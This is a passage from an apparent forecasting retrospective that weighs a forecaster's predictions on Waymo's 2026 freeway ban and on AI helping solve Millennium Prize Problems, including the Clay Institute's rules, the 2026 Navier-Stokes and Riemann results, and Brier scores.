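On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles controlling traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but it stopped freeway rides in every market where it offered them. The ban will last until the company convinces the department that it has fixed the problem. About a week later Waymo filed safety recalls covering 4,488 vehicles.

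This resembles the backlash in Mayland's pre-mortem but is milder, because the cars can still carry passengers on city streets. Waymo had earlier halted freeway rides for more than two months in the spring and summer of 2026. Its California rides in July and August averaged about 9% below June's level, then rose roughly 24% in September, after freeway service had begun to return. The timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the dip, but if it did, a ban of a few months would set Waymo back much less than the flat year Mayland worried about.

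The 2026 figures can't settle the question, because they cover only Waymo and the answer has to include every company. A large Level 4 service from Tesla could close much of the gap in 2027, and Waymo's numbers don't help predict whether that will happen. FRI will also need a new estimate of the whole market, since its current one dates from 2024.

The ride counts also can't show whether Mayland was right about what held growth back. He blamed regulation and physical obstacles such as manufacturing. The freeway ban fits his point about regulation, but the empty miles in California don't fit well with his point about physical obstacles, at least for that quarter. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have been preparing for new territory or recovering from the freeway pause. He also suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand. If so, a shortage of passengers, which Mayland didn't mention, was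 also holding growth back.

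## His forecast that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem

The other forecast that Mayland explained to Reynolds is about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of the hardest unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for a solution to each. LEAP's second survey asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially assist in solving one of them by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. When the survey ran, the only one solved was the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

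Mayland's probabilities were 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2030 figure was about twice the median expert's 20.4% and the median superforecaster's 20.5%. For 2040, the median expert gave 60%, and a quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, just above Mayland's figure.

### What counts as a yes

Murphy and colleagues print the resolution criteria in full. A yes answer requires "credible reports by CMI", the Clay Institute, that a solution has been found, either by AI or by humans "who testify to substantial AI assistance". The assistance counts as substantial if a majority of five mathematicians who specialise in the problem's field agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without credible reports from the institute, the answer is no.

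Mayland thought "substantially assist" was highly subjective wording. The panel of five made it clearer, but he still allowed for some people reading it more liberally. He thought "solved" was clear, and told Reynolds that a mathematician's claim or a story in the *New York Times* would not be enough because the Clay Institute had to say the problem was solved.

### The two-year wait

He therefore looked up how the institute decides. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, which its board approved in September 2018, requires a solution to appear first in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must accept the solution. If the institute then thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts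 in the field, to examine it.

The question could resolve yes by the end of 2027 only if someone published a solution by the end of 2025, less than four months after the survey closed, and the institute approved it as soon as the two years were up. Mayland called the likelihood negligible. He found the rule "super satisfying" because it let him push his forecast almost to zero and expect a good Brier score.

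Under the same rule, a solution would have to be in print by the end of 2028 to count for the 2030 forecast, though Mayland didn't say this explicitly to Reynolds. If he applied the rule consistently, he must have put the chance of an AI-assisted solution by then above 40%. If he gave the institute only an even chance of finishing in time, he would have needed to put the chance of a solution at 80%.

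Mayland noted that seven years passed between the publication of the proof of the Poincaré conjecture and the institute's announcement that it had met the conditions for the prize. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026) gives 2002 as the year Perelman put his proof online and 2010 as the year of the announcement. At the pace Mayland described, only a solution published by 2023 would count in 2030. His 40% forecast therefore makes sense only if he expected the institute to act much faster this time.

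### Base rates and benchmarks

Reynolds suggested a base rate of one solution every 25 years, because mathematicians had solved one problem since 2000. Mayland objected that the problems are much older than the prize. The Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, date from 1822. P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, dates from 1971. He estimated that the seven problems had existed for about 100 years on average, with one solved.

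In a rough calculation, the choice of base rate makes a large difference. At one solution every 25 years, the chance of another between September 2025 and the end of 2030 is about 19%. Counting each of the seven problems as open for a century gives one solution in 700 problem-years, and at that rate the chance that at least one of the remaining six is solved in the same period is only about 4%. The first figure is close to the panel's medians, though that may be a coincidence. Mayland's 40% is about nine times the second, so nearly all of it must have come from his beliefs about AI.

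When Reynolds asked whether AI's scores on mathematics tests were a useful guide, Mayland said, "I don't know." He thought the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, was somewhat closer to the Millennium problems than the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. But the Millennium problems require deep thought over very long periods, which made it hard to draw conclusions from either.

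He also had in mind Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex calculation, can be easy for machines, while tasks people do without thinking, such as moving objects around, can be hard for them. The problems seemed extremely hard to Mayland, but he thought some might be relatively easy for a system with enough computing power, so he tried not to let his intuition bias his forecast too far downward.

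### Hassabis's prediction

The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said early in 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. A prediction-market page, *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, traces the remark to a January interview with the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. It also links to a June report in *El País* that DeepMind was working on the Navier-Stokes problem with the Spanish mathematician Javier Gómez Serrano.

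Mayland then had to decide whether Hassabis was serious or exaggerating. Nobody can know everything, Mayland said, so a forecaster is essentially "a bullshit filter". He didn't tell Reynolds why he decided Hassabis was serious.

As the head of a company, Hassabis can see unpublished results, but optimistic predictions also help him attract investors and staff. His prediction is useful evidence only if he would have been less likely to make it had the work been going badly. If Mayland started from the panel's 20%, then to reach 40% he would have had to believe that Hassabis was about 2.7 times as likely to make the prediction if AI was going to succeed by 2030 as if it wasn't.

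That seems reasonable for this remark, because Hassabis gave a date close enough to embarrass him if he was wrong, for a result that outside mathematicians could check. His remark that AI might "one day" cure all disease, which Murphy and colleagues also quote, has no deadline and deserves much less weight. The report in *El País* added some detail but came from the same project, so it was hardly independent confirmation. Published results are better evidence. In November 2025, after the survey had closed, Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* (2025) reported significant progress towards the Navier-Stokes problem by a team that included DeepMind researchers.

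The year and a half Hassabis had predicted ended in mid-2026, and OpenAI solved the problem that September. Hassabis was wrong about the company but missed the date by only about two months. His mistake about the company didn't hurt Mayland's forecast, because the LEAP question covered any AI.

Mayland was surprised that the rest of the panel hadn't given the remark more weight. He said some of them might never have seen it. He also thought the Clay Institute's fine print might be lowering their forecasts, and that this "could be fair".

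### His view of the pace of AI

Mayland based his 2040 forecast on his view that there was "a pretty good chance we're going to have super powerful AI" by then, which might make the problems solvable.

In his pre-mortem, he imagined that he might have overestimated how hard the problems were for AI because of Moravec's paradox, or believed too much of the hype about larger models and new designs. He guessed there was "more of a probability that I'm underestimating progress than overestimating", since DeepMind was already using AI on such problems and the AI was not going to get worse. Taken literally, that is a reason to raise the forecast until the two errors seem equally likely, but he didn't explain why he stayed at 40%.

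These are views about how fast AI will improve. Mayland didn't discuss with Reynolds whether powerful AI would be dangerous or how governments should regulate it. He mentioned regulation only as something that could slow driverless cars.

### Navier-Stokes and Riemann

AI solved one Millennium problem and helped solve another within eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. The first was the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down for a fluid that starts out moving smoothly. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that they can. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model found the proof in roughly 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to translate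 it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about a function whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a related result in the attempt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced a proof that he said he had discovered "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

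Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code without a paper. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reported that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the logic.

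Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result than OpenAI's, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Naru News listed no 2026 solutions to the other four problems: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the Yang-Mills problem in particle physics.

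The speed surprised people who follow the subject closely. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. According to Williams, superforecasters in a later LEAP survey gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Mayland had guessed that he was more likely to underestimate AI than to overestimate it, and so far that seems right, at least for mathematics.

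### Whether the Clay Institute's statements count

The Clay Mathematics Institute has welcomed both results but has not recognised either under its prize rules. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (11 September 2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled" and described the institute's own process as "deliberately unhurried". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and said that reaching "rigorous human understanding" of the proof would be arduous. The institute conceded that its rules date from a time when computer proof-checking was far less developed, but said the principles behind them remained valid.

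FRI's criteria require only credible reports by the institute that a solution has been found, and don't mention the prize or the two-year wait. There is only a weak argument that the December statement qualifies, because the institute was describing Alpöge's announcement and did not itself declare the problem solved. Mayland's reading is more natural, since the institute normally gives its verdict through the prize process. But a plainer statement in 2027 that Navier-Stokes is solved could meet the criteria even without a prize, so his 2% forecast was riskier than he suggested to Reynolds.

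The Navier-Stokes proof should easily pass the test for substantial assistance, because OpenAI's system produced the proof itself. The Riemann proof is harder to judge, because Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The five mathematicians would have to decide whether he could have found the proof without that help. Alessandro Masullo wrote a rival draft of about 940 pages without AI. If it held up, it would show that a person could prove the hypothesis unaided, though not that anyone could have found Alpöge's proof that way. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

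### How the forecasts could score

The table gives the Brier score for each forecast under either answer. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2027: 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Mayland, 2030: 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Median expert, 2030: 20.4% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, 2040: 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Median expert, 2040: 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If the two-year rule applies, the answer for 2027 is no and Mayland's score will be almost perfect, even though AI solved Navier-Stokes more than a year before the deadline. He would have earned that score by reading the rules carefully, and it wouldn't measure how well he foresaw the mathematics. If FRI accepts a less formal report from the institute, he will get nearly the worst score possible.

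For 2030, Mayland's forecast will score 0.27 better than the median expert's if the answer is yes and 0.12 worse if it is no. His forecast has the better expected score if the chance of a yes is above 30.2%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. With two solutions already found, that chance now depends mostly on how quickly journals and the Clay Institute act.

Navier-Stokes has the better prospects of the two because OpenAI published a written proof along with the code. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, but under the institute's rules someone still has to publish a solution in a qualifying outlet, and must do so by the end of 2028 for it to count in 2030. The institute can relax its conditions for the outlet if experts advise that a solution is probably correct. That exception doesn't cover the two-year wait, although the institute can change any of its rules.

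Computer checking should make the process faster than it was for Perelman's proof, because it leaves little doubt about correctness. Mathematicians still have to understand the arguments, and the institute has said it won't hurry. A chance above 30% seems reasonable, which favours Mayland's forecast over the median expert's. But if the institute takes as long as it did over the Poincaré conjecture, it will recognise neither solution before 2033, and the median expert will have the better score.
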